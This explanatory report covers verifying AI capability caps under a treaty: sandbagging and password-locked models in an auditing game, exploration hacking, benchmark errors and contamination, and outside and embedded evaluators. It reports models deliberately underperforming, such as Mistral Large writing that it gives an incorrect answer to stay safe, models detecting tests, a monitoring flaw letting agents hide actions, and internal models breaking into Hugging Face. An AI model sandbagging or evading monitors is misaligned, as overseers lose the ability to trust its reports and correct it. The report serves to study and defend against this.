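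In a 40-hour practice game with simpler models, the blue team had done fairly well. It read transcripts and caught one of two sandbagging models, which sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes, and it did not wrongly accuse any honest model. For the final game, the red team trained its two sandbagging models to imitate a real, smaller model, so their mistakes looked like those of a less able model.

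The blue team first had 160 person-hours in which it could prompt the models and examine their internal activity, but not train them. It then had 80 more hours in which it could also train them. The table gives the team's stated confidence that each model was hiding ability.

| Model | What the red team had made | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hides ability on many kinds of task | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
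| Oak | Hides ability only on hacking exercises | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Honest, but overuses double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switches language | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

These percentages probably overstate how sure the team was, because it could win only by giving every sandbagging model at least 90% and every honest model at most 50%. Even so, it classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin flips would get two and a half right on average.

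In the first phase, the blue team reported that Cedar was the only model fit for release. It had tried many prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unusual jumps in score. But honest models' scores also jumped, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task. Yew was a copy of the small model the team used as its trusted reference, unchanged except for extra layers that did nothing. Because it looked like a large model and performed like a small one, the team found its ordinary failures suspicious. A treaty inspector could likewise suspect a developer of hiding capabilities when its large model is just not very good.

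The most accurate evidence in that phase came from probes, simple classifiers that compare a model's internal activity with its activity when playing a dishonest character. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests. But Baobab's double negatives also triggered high scores, and the probes gave no useful signal on Oak. The blue team could not tell which scores to trust and mostly disregarded them.

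Training quickly revealed Cedar's hidden abilities. The blue team repeatedly trained Cedar on one correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores then rose on the other tasks in the test, past the level that the password would have unlocked. Training on a solution to a science question also raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points. The team saw this pattern across several tests and correctly concluded that Cedar had been performing below its ability on a broad range of tasks.

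The same permission made the team's verdict on Oak worse. The team had no time to set up training on tasks that involve tools, so it trained Oak on reasoning and programming, where Oak was hiding nothing. Oak's hacking score did not change, and the team became less suspicious. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that training Oak on one correct solution to a hacking exercise would have raised its hacking score by about 35 points. This fits Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that training examples work best when they come from the subjects that the lock covers. An inspector who trains a model only on tasks that are easy to set up could miss a lock on other tasks and wrongly conclude that the model is hiding nothing.

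One correct example of the task therefore restored full performance in both sandbagging models. But it also raised Baobab's science score and the trusted reference model's score on some reasoning tasks by 10 points each. On noughts and crosses, most models' scores rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

The experiment was small, with ten models counting the practice game, one blue team, and two final sandbagging models made from the same Llama model. Taylor and colleagues caution that it cannot give a detection rate. All the tasks had clear right answers, which makes training and scoring easier than for open-ended research. The rules also barred the red team from training its models to fool probes, a restriction that no developer would observe. But the blue team had a short deadline and could not compare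 the suspect models with one another or try to identify the models the red team had made them from. A treaty could give inspectors more time and information.

### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Negotiators could therefore apply the cap to a model's score after an agreed amount of further training. In the invented example, the inspector counts 70 passes, trains a copy of the weights on the agreed examples and repeats the test. If the trained copy passes 100 tasks, the model is over the cap, and the inspector does not have to prove that anyone meant to cheat.

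This would also cover honest mistakes. Suppose a developer tries to comply with the treaty by training its model to lose its research skills. As Greenblatt and colleagues point out, methods for removing a dangerous ability often suppress it without erasing it, so the developer could sincerely declare a low score for a model that still has the skills. A rule based on intent would have to treat this developer differently from one that had locked the skills behind a password, even though the two models might be equally capable.

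But such a rule makes the amount of training part of the legal limit. Enough training could teach a model with no lock to pass, while too little leaves a lock in place. The right amount is hard to find, as Oak shows. Its password raised its hacking score by 13 points, but training on a single example raised it by about 35. Either the example taught Oak something or the password had not released everything it could do. If the extra 22 points were all newly learned, the same training could take a model with no lock in the invented example from 35% to 57%, over the 40% cap.

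The inspector can reduce how much the training examples teach the model by keeping them separate from the test. If an example shows how to speed up one program and the test includes a nearly identical program, the model can copy the method, much as the models in the auditing game copied winning moves. If one example improves results on many different tasks, copying is a less likely explanation, and the model probably had much of the ability already.

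Separation conflicts with covering every skill that the developer might have locked. If the 200 tasks fall into 40 groups, a developer could lock only a few groups, so the inspector might need an example from each. Forty examples would teach an honest developer's model more than a single example would. The inspector could instead train a separate copy of the model on each group and test it on other tasks from that group. This would limit how much any one copy learns, but it would take 40 training runs, and each group would need enough tasks to measure a change.

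The parties could estimate the effect of teaching by running the agreed training on models they trust. If honest models typically gain 10 points, the treaty could set the cap on trained scores at 50% instead of 40%. An honest model that scores 35% would reach about 45% and stay under the cap. A locked model that scores 35% but could score 55% would reach at least 55% if the training removed the lock, and would exceed the cap. However, if gains among honest models ranged from 0 to 20 points, an honest model that scores 35% could also reach 55%. The auditing game included too few honest models to show how wide the range is.

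The trusted models would also have to resemble the suspect one. A model close to mastering the task may gain a lot from an example without having hidden anything, and a weak model may gain little because it cannot follow the example. The treaty should fix in advance when to stop training. In the auditing game, the blue team tested each model at several points during training and kept the highest score. This suits a search for hidden ability but favours lucky results.

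Governments might reasonably decide to count some of the skill that a model gains from training during the inspection. If a day of training takes a model from 35% to 55%, its developer can do the same the day after the inspectors leave. How much training the skill requires then matters more than whether it was already in the weights. The cap could apply to the highest score that an inspector can reach with, say, 100 training examples and a stated amount of computing. Honest developers would have to leave a margin below the cap, and they would probably object to failing an inspection because of abilities that their models did not yet have.

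### What permission to train involves

The inspector needs the right to change the weights of a copy of the model, because prompts and transcripts may never reveal a capability that training has hidden well. In the first phase of the auditing game, the blue team had the weights and 160 person-hours but did no training, and it wrongly concluded that the model Cedar was not hiding capabilities.

If the developer did the training itself, the inspector would have to trust it to use the agreed examples and return the right model for testing. The secure environments described earlier would therefore need to support training, which is not on the list of permitted operations in Pour Demain's test. Training also changes the weights, so the trained copy no longer matches the hash the developer provided. The signed verdict would have to record the original hash, the training program and the examples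 to show that the tested copy came from the declared model.

The developer would also worry that a successful inspection might produce a model over the cap, inside a room that a rival helps to control. The parties would have to erase that copy afterwards and release only the score.

### Long tasks and models that resist training

Nobody has shown that one example is enough for research tasks that take hours or days. The best evidence from tasks with tools is Oak's improvement on 78 short hacking exercises. Taylor and colleagues measured this improvement after the game, when they already knew what Oak was hiding. They doubt that anyone can write ideal examples for open-ended research. They also warn that training a reasoning model to imitate another model's solutions could disrupt its distinctive way of reasoning and lower its score.

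Checking a cap is somewhat easier than measuring everything a model can do. The inspector only has to get the score above 40%, so examples from competent human engineers might be enough even if the model could outperform those engineers. Examples from weaker models would be riskier, because they left Greenblatt and colleagues' models far below their true level.

Reinforcement learning needs no examples, and it would suit many of the invented treaty's tasks because a program can check whether the model has passed. But it works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a locked model passes a hard task once in 10,000 attempts, a round of 640 attempts will most likely contain no success to reward. If each attempt takes an hour, the inspector would need about 10,000 hours of model time to expect one pass.

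A developer can also train a model to resist reinforcement learning. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to avoid the actions that reinforcement learning would need to reward. Reinforcement learning then failed to recover the models' abilities in biosecurity and AI research tasks, though they performed normally on related tasks. Because the invented treaty is about AI research, a developer might use this technique to defeat the inspector's main alternative to training on written examples. The score after training would then stay low and look like evidence of compliance.

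### Models that underperform unprompted

In the experiments described so far, the experimenter, standing in for a developer, chose to hide the capability. A model may also underperform because of something it works out during the test. Tice and colleagues told Mistral Large to do its best on 30 school mathematics problems, but left a note among its files warning that the developer would not release a model that did too well. It solved about two-thirds of the problems. In one wrong answer it wrote, "I will provide an incorrect answer to stay within the safe range." Two copies with added noise solved all 30 and did not mention the note.

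The set-up came from earlier work by Meinke and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 underperformed in similar circumstances. The experimenters had planted a reason for these models to fail but had not told them to. The results show that models can respond to such an incentive, but not how often they would do so in a real inspection.

A model would also have to recognise inspections in order to hold back only during them. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. Jang and colleagues found in 2026 that current leading models, given enough information about their training, sometimes reason explicitly about limiting what they try. They did so more often when they picked up this information indirectly from their surroundings. Removing any mention of the inspection from the prompt may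 therefore not conceal it, since a sealed environment and a familiar list of 200 research tasks could reveal it.

Unprompted underperformance may be easier to notice than a lock, because a model that has to decide whether to fail may write out its reasons, as Mistral Large did, whereas a locked model needs no such reasoning. An honest developer would also have good reason to help the inspector, and could run the agreed training before declaring a score. But Taylor and colleagues warn that a model might perform well when it detects training and keep underperforming elsewhere. Interviews with staff would not expose such underperformance, because nobody at the company would know about it.

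## Agreed tests, secret tests and mixtures of the two

A developer that has read the 200 tasks can train its model to fail them without losing its other skills. The inspector could prevent this by keeping the tasks secret, but the developer would then have to let a rival run unknown tasks on its most valuable model and could not point out faulty ones.

### The case for openness and the case for secrecy

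With agreed tests, both states read every task and scoring rule before they sign. Their engineers can try the tasks, object to unfair ones and correct mistakes. An honest developer can also test its own model before an inspection to find out whether it complies.

Knowing which tests the inspector will run also helps the developer guard its secrets. Baker and colleagues point out that the developer can then predict some of what should leave the secure room and check that nothing else does. If the tests are secret, the developer can only limit how much information leaves.

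That limit needs to be tight when the inspector chooses the tasks. A count of passes carries just under eight bits, but a list of which tasks the model passed carries 200. The inspector could write each task so that the result answers a question about the developer, such as whether its model can describe an unpublished training method. Two hundred such answers could be valuable to a rival. Baker and colleagues suggest releasing as little as a pass or fail. They also mention the alternative of showing the developer more of the tests, but warn that this would make cheating easier.

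Baker and colleagues favour simple, open-source designs for monitoring equipment that both sides have examined. A well-designed device stays secure after an opponent has studied it, but a test question loses much of its value once the developer has read it. The parties could therefore publish the software that runs and scores the test, and keep only the questions secret.

### Errors in both kinds of test

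Public tests can contain a surprising number of errors. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 500 software bugs that many companies used to compare their models. A model passes a task if its fix satisfies checks that the model cannot see. In 2024, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept the best 500. For the audit, at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs.

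The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the checks accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task's checks required a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the checks tested features that the description had left out. The audit covered only tasks that o3 found hard, so these percentages don't apply to the other 362 tasks in the suite. The faulty tasks it found number about 82, or 16% of the whole suite.

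OpenAI recommended a newer suite, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the suite's 731 public tasks were broken. AI agents and a researcher had found 200 broken tasks, and engineers had found 249 in a separate review. Some faults can raise scores. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the checks were too weak, so an incomplete fix could pass.

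FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, is mostly secret and had many errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version released in June, for which Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Only 12 of the remaining problems are public.

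These figures don't establish that secret tests contain more errors than public ones, since the subjects and auditing methods differed. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months before OpenAI reported its audit, so publication didn't lead to quick corrections. But it does let anyone look up the "get_annotation" task and judge whether OpenAI was right about it, whereas very few people outside Epoch can do the same for a FrontierMath problem.

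Errors like these could decide whether a model complies with a cap. Suppose 60 of the 200 tasks in the invented example wrongly fail every correct answer. A model that can do half the tasks passes 70 of the other 140 and scores 35%. Once someone fixes the 60 tasks, the same model scores about 50% and breaches the cap. Its developer has no reason to report the faults, but the other state's engineers would have one if they could read the tasks.

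Epoch's corrections to FrontierMath raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary on the news site backlist. Under a treaty, such a correction could suddenly put an honest developer over the cap, so the parties would need to adjust the cap whenever they repaired the tests.

### When the developer has seen the questions

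OpenAI's audit also found that every model it tested had been trained on some of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 rounds per task. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and the correct fix when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, GPT-5.2 recalled a setting from the software's release notes that the checks required but the task description did not mention.

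Such exposure, known as contamination, raises scores, whereas a developer cheating under a cap wants to lower them. The audit is therefore only indirect evidence about a treaty. But it shows that models can recognise individual tasks from very little text, and a model that can recognise a task could also learn to fail it.

Contamination could harm an honest developer. A model able to pass 70 tasks might pass 85 because its training data happened to include published solutions. It would then exceed the cap without having the skill the treaty was meant to limit.

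The usual protections rely on developers wanting to keep test material out of their training data. OpenAI recommends password-protecting test files and respecting canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that test creators insert so that developers can filter the files out. A developer planning to suppress its score could search for the same strings to collect the tasks.

FrontierMath shows how much a secret suite can depend on a contract. OpenAI commissioned and owns its 300 core problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI has access to the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50, for which it was to receive only the problems. Epoch was still finalising that set when it published this explanation. An Epoch representative said in a comment under the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the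 two organisations had a verbal agreement not to use the material in training.

Holding back only the solutions makes sense as a guard against inflated scores. It would do little against a developer under a cap, which can train a model to answer a question wrongly without knowing the right answer. Epoch used a stricter arrangement for Tier 4, the hardest problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch kept both the questions and the solutions for the other 20.

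A secret question can also leak the first time a tester uses it, because sending it to a developer's servers shows it to the developer. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that Epoch AI ran one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's servers for data security. ARC Prize calls one of its task sets "semi-private" because outside companies may have seen the tasks in this way. An inspection in secure hardware would prevent such leaks as long as the hardware remained secure.

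### Drawing tasks from an agreed generator

The parties could agree on a program that writes tasks instead of on the tasks themselves. In the invented example, the program might pick one of 50 training programs and insert three of 100 known causes of slowness for the model to find and remove. That gives about eight million possible tasks. Both sides could read the program and test it on thousands of examples beforehand.

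Neither side should control which tasks are drawn. After the developer has handed over the hash of its weights, each side picks a secret number and gives the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers, check them against the hashes and use the sum to choose the 200 tasks. Each side fixes its number before seeing the other's, so neither can steer the result. A side that sees the other's number first might refuse to reveal its own, so the treaty would have to count a refusal as a failed inspection.

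Unlike hand-picking, the draw also makes the 200 tasks a random sample of all the tasks the program can produce.

But all eight million tasks involve finding planted causes of slowness in 50 known programs, which is a small part of AI research. The developer also has the generator, so it could produce 100,000 practice tasks and train its model to fail anything that resembles them.

### Secret tests that the inspector reveals later

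An inspector who writes secret tasks can commit to them the same way the developer commits to its weights. Before the inspection, the inspector adds a long random string to each task and its scoring rule, hashes the result and gives the developer the 200 hashes. The random strings stop the developer from confirming a guess by hashing it. After the test, the inspector reveals the tasks, scoring rules and random strings, and the developer checks that they match the hashes.

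The commitment prevents the inspector from swapping in easier tasks after learning something about the model. Revealing the tasks lets the developer contest faulty ones, and the parties can recalculate the score without them. The reveal comes too late to stop a question designed to extract a secret, because the inspector already has the answer. But it would expose the attempt, which might discourage a state that wants inspections to continue.

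The inspector cannot safely reuse a task after revealing it. One compromise is to reveal a random 40 of the 200 tasks at each inspection. If ten of the 200 were designed to extract secrets, the sample would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the developer would expect to find about 12 broken ones in the sample and could demand a review of the rest. The inspector could reuse the other 160 tasks and would have to write only 40 new ones for the next inspection.

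### Comparing a public half with a secret half

A treaty could also use an agreed set of tasks and a secret set together. Suppose a model passes 62 of 200 public tasks, or 31%, and 104 of 200 secret ones, or 52%. The standard errors are about 3.3 and 3.5 points, so the standard error of the gap is

√(3.3² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.8 points

The gap of 21 points is about 4.4 standard errors. If the two halves are equally hard, chance would produce a gap this large in this direction about once in 150,000 inspections. The most likely explanation would be that the developer had trained the model to fail the public tasks. If the tasks came in groups of five similar ones, with the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, the same gap would be about 2.9 standard errors, which is still strong evidence.

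The calculation cannot by itself show suppression if the secret half is easier, because the difference in difficulty would also produce a gap. If it is 10 points easier for an ordinary model, only 11 points of the gap are left to explain, or about 2.3 standard errors. If it is 21 points easier, the difference in difficulty explains the whole gap.

GPT-5 Pro did better on the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI had not seen than on those it had, but the gap probably means very little. Across two runs, the model solved eight of the 48 private Tier 4 problems at least once, and Epoch AI reports that five of the eight were in the held-out set. It therefore solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 11% of those OpenAI had seen. OpenAI had good reason to want a high score, though an inspector might take the difference for suppression. If the eight solved problems had been distributed at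 random among the 48, at least five would have been in the held-out set about 18% of the time.

Test designers can make the halves equally hard by measuring how difficult people find the tasks. ARC Prize tried out the puzzles for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of its test, on more than 400 members of the public. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* describes choosing the public and private sets so that people find them similarly difficult. ARC Prize expects a model's scores on the two sets to differ by less than one percentage point unless the model's developer has tuned it to one of them. Measuring difficulty this way would be expensive for research tasks. If each of 400 tasks took an engineer a day and two engineers tried each one, the trial would take 800 days of engineers' time.

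It would be cheaper to write all 400 tasks first and publish a random half. Any difference in difficulty would then be due to chance, which the standard error already allows for. The public half would also indicate the quality of the secret half. If the developer's engineers found 60 broken tasks among the 200 they could read, there would probably be about 60 among the other 200. Both advantages would fade as people corrected the public tasks and models learned the solutions, so inspectors should compare the halves as originally written. They could also run trusted open models on both halves to see whether scores differ even when nobody has tried to create a gap.

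The parties would have to decide who writes the secret half. If the two states inspect each other, each would presumably write the other's secret tasks. A score of 40% might then be harder to reach in one country than in the other. Running the same open models on both suites would reveal any difference in difficulty, though that difference might vary from model to model.

The significance of a gap between the public and secret scores also depends on which tasks the cap covers. If the 40% cap covers both halves, a score of 52% on the secret tasks is itself a violation, and inspectors don't need to show that the developer suppressed the public score. The comparison is more useful when both scores are under the cap, such as 25% on the public half and 38% on the secret half. That gap, about 2.8 standard errors, suggests that someone has tampered with the model. Baker and colleagues propose that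 inspectors respond to ambiguous findings in steps, starting with requests for clarification and focused investigations, then moving to more intrusive checks, temporary pauses or partial penalties. Here the focused investigation could involve training a copy of the weights further.

### Secrecy does not reveal a skill suppressed as a whole

A developer that expects secret questions can suppress the whole skill. Suppose a model can pass 52% of AI research tasks, but the developer trains it to pass only 31%, whichever tasks it is given, unless the prompt contains a password. The model then scores about 31% on both the public and secret halves of the test, so there is no gap between them and the secret half appears to confirm the public one.

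Keeping the questions secret cannot prevent a developer from training its model to fail the test. The treaty has to name the skill it limits, so the developer can write its own AI research tasks and train the model to fail those.

An inspector could test for AI research skill using a task from another field. For example, speeding up a weather simulation takes much the same engineering as speeding up a training program, but a lock that responds to AI research might not respond to meteorology. The developer could counter this by extending the lock to all performance engineering. And because the treaty caps AI research, a surprisingly high score on the weather task would be a reason to investigate further but would not prove a violation.

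Secret tests may still help, because a developer who doesn't know what will be tested has to hide more capabilities to cheat. In the auditing game described earlier, further training exposed Cedar's broad suppression but missed Oak's narrow suppression. Two models are only slight evidence that broad suppression is easier to find, but when suppression is broad, an inspector is at least more likely to choose a training example from a suppressed subject.

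### Tests too dangerous to share

Some tests have to stay secret because of what they would reveal. Baker and colleagues use evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as an example of what inspectors might verify. A good question about making a pathogen more contagious, together with its marking scheme, is hazardous information. A correct answer is hazardous too, so the secure room would need a way to erase the model's responses as well as protect the questions. A government might also refuse to show a rival which steps it considers decisive in building a weapon.

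The inspector could commit to such tasks by hash but could never publish them. Only a few specialists with security clearance could look for errors, whereas six engineers examined each audited task in SWE-bench Verified. Professional mathematicians wrote and checked the FrontierMath problems, yet 42% still needed correcting or removing. Serious mistakes would probably remain in a weapons suite for longer, and the developer could do little about a false result.

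Specialists from both sides might review a random sample of the tasks inside the secure room and take out only a list of faults. Two nuclear powers might accept this for nuclear questions, because each already has most of the knowledge and both want to keep it from others. The parties could instead test the same laboratory skills on a harmless organism. They could then publish the tasks, but they would have to assume that a model was equally skilled with the dangerous organism.

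### How long a suite lasts

Recent suites have lasted about a year before the best models could solve nearly everything in them. Epoch's original Tier 4 set dates from July 2025, and GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13% on it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model it is named after scored 98% on Epoch's corrected version of Tier 4. On SWE-Bench Pro, leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI, although about 30% of the tasks were broken.

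Saturation is less of a problem for a cap than for a ranking. If every leading model scores 98% on a suite, the results can still show that all of them exceed a 40% cap, even though they cannot show which model is best. The speed of improvement matters more. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose by about seven points a month. At that rate, a developer that declares 31% could have a successor at the cap in less than six weeks, long before an annual inspection.

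The parties would still need new tasks, because old ones leak or turn out to be faulty and AI research changes. If the inspector revealed 40 tasks after each of ten inspections a year, it would need 400 replacements each year. SWE-bench Verified kept fewer than a third of its candidate tasks, so producing 400 usable ones might take more than 1,300 attempts.

Each new suite also needs its own cap. Inspectors could run a range of open models on both the old and new tasks to find the new score that corresponds to 40% on the old suite. If models near 40% on the old tasks score about 28% on the new ones, the cap becomes 28%. Before agreeing to the change, both governments would know how their own models were likely to score, and each would have a stake in which open models the inspectors used.

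Corrections can also apply to past inspections. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in its scoring program for one Tier 4 problem, re-marked the answers it had stored, and found that five model configurations had answered correctly. For a second problem, the fault was in the question, so Epoch ran the corrected version on every model that had scored over 10%. A treaty body that had erased the model's answers to protect the developer could not make either kind of correction without asking for the weights again.

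## What outside evaluators of frontier models have been able to confirm

The closest equivalent to a treaty inspector today is an outside team that tests a company's newest model with the company's permission. Government institutes in Britain and the United States do this, as do METR and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers. These teams have found flaws that the developers missed. But they mostly run their own tests on whatever version the developer provides, so their work offers little evidence on whether outsiders can confirm a score the developer has declared.

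### What evaluators usually receive

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews public accounts of outside testing of frontier models. Most evaluators have black-box access, meaning they send prompts through an interface and read the model's answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, or the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access covers all of the model's internal activity and also lets evaluators design the training method. Based on published information, the paper reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

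Evaluators also have little time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three people working full-time can put in about 120 hours in a week. In the auditing game described earlier, the blue team had 240 hours and access to the weights, and still misjudged three of the five models. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which would give the same three people 480 hours. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

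AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have had deeper access to the models' safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them several versions of the filters that screen prompts and answers, with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. This helps evaluators find ways around the filters, but an inspector checking a cap needs to know what the model can do without them.

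Developers have given METR and SecureBio versions of their models with the safeguards removed. This matters for a cap because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. Charnock and colleagues warn that results obtained only with safeguards on can make a system look less dangerous than it is. If the model in the invented example refused 30 of the 200 tasks but could pass 20 of those 30, removing the refusals would raise its passes from 70 to 90, or 45%, which is over the cap. Reading the model's reasoning can help an evaluator distinguish a refusal from a real limit. But the developer prepares the version without safeguards, and an evaluator who works through an interface has to trust that the developer changed nothing else.

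Evaluators have more say over what they test than over the access they get. UK AISI sets its own priorities, which include misuse. It tests models that appear to have beaten the previous best on general benchmarks, and considers retesting a model when its developer adds tools, increases the length of text it can handle or offers a new way to fine-tune it. A new scaffold built by someone other than the developer can also be a reason to retest. A treaty body would need similar triggers for retesting, because a better scaffold could appear soon after an inspection.

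Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, all with at least 20 business days:

- AL1 is black-box access, including a version without safeguards, and brief statements about the developer's own test results.
- AL2 adds further training on the evaluator's data, the probabilities the model gives to each token, and a detailed description of the developer's test methods.
- AL3 adds white-box access, the design of the scaffold, and full reports and transcripts of the developer's own tests.

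They consider AL2 clearly within companies' reach today. With it, a treaty inspector could look for a password lock by training the model, but only through the developer's interface. The inspector would need AL3 to rebuild the declared scaffold. Even at AL3, the weights can stay on the developer's servers, so the inspector would still need a hash and secure hardware to establish which model was running.

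The token probabilities in AL2 would save an inspector some work. An evaluator with black-box access has to ask a model the same multiple-choice question many times to find out how often it picks the right option. With the probabilities, one run may be enough. They help much less with long research tasks, where success depends on thousands of tokens and on the programs the model runs.

### Comparing an outside result with the developer's own

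Charnock and colleagues mention only one comparison of this kind, and it is very limited. OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. From an assurance like that, an evaluator cannot tell how closely the results agree or whether the two teams tested under similar conditions.

Under a cap, the assurance would come from the developer, which would have the most to gain from agreement. A developer whose best internal test gave 95 passes could truthfully say that the inspector's 70 did not contradict that result, because the developer had used a better scaffold. Comparing settings and individual outcomes would be much more informative, as OpenAI's repeat of ARC Prize's puzzle test showed. Publishing pairs of scores from honest developers would also start to give a treaty body the kind of record that the IAEA already has.

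Government institutes have begun to write down common methods. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers topics including how to define an evaluation's aims and select its tests. Agreement on these methods would make a re-run easier to arrange, but it is no substitute for data on how closely two institutes' results match.

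### Which version to test

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may keep changing the model after outsiders have started testing it. Charnock and colleagues point out that over 20 business days, these changes may make the evaluator's version too different from the one the developer releases.

Suppose an inspector gives one checkpoint ten attempts at a long hacking exercise and it completes three. A later checkpoint of the same model completes six out of ten. A treaty body that had approved the first checkpoint would want to know whether the one now in use is much more capable, but these results can't settle the question. There are 167,960 ways to distribute nine successes among 20 attempts, and 62,120 of them give a split at least as uneven as three and six. If the checkpoints were equally capable, chance would therefore produce such a split about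 37% of the time. (Statisticians call this calculation Fisher's exact test.)

The later checkpoint could still be twice as good. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the inspector would need more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Requiring the developer to submit the later checkpoint for a full inspection would be safer than inferring from a few attempts that nothing important had changed.

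Waiting for the final version causes a different problem because, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out, a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. In July 2026, internal OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught this. Many risks also depend on the company's controls, which a test of the model alone does not measure.

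If the cap applied only to finished models, a developer could do AI research for months with a checkpoint that passes 110 tasks, then submit a weakened version for inspection. The treaty would therefore have to cover every version in use within the company.

Apollo Research also proposes training-run assessments, in which outsiders examine earlier checkpoints, training examples and the rewards the model received. An inspector might detect a password lock from these records without trying to unlock it. If one checkpoint passes 110 tasks and the next passes 62, the inspector would examine the training between them and might find the examples that taught the model to fail. A dishonest developer could withhold those examples or add the lock in a small separate run, so the inspector would also need a way to check that the records were complete.

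### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can see most of these records only from inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who have much the same access as employees and usually work in its offices. Sam Altman then made a similar commitment for OpenAI.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that embedded assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would first cover how companies monitor and restrict the AI agents they use internally, and whether models behave as their developers intend. The paper adds that embedded evaluators could eventually check compliance with commitments to slow AI development, which would make their job similar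 to a treaty inspector's.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a lab that studies how models work internally. The table lists the main work inside the two companies where its staffing or length is public.

| Evaluators | Company and date | Staff and time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
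| METR | Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Some of the systems that monitor AI agents |
| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Three people, six days on site | The agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack |
| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI, 21 July–11 August 2026 | Two people, three weeks | The system that monitors agents |
| METR | Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six people | Models, safety practices and risk management |
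| Apollo Research | OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls |
| Transluce | OpenAI, due to start in early December 2026 | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

On the early visits, METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A treaty inspector who found a fault in a declared test would need the right to return and test the repair.

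The Hugging Face investigation also gives some evidence about AI inspectors, which Baker and colleagues considered as a way to protect secrets. The investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They wrote that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators could not question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, so they could not always check an agent's conclusion at its source.

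OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment (whether models behave as intended) and safeguards, so none of them involves re-running a capability evaluation to check a declared score. METR's work at Anthropic is broad enough that it might eventually include such a re-run.

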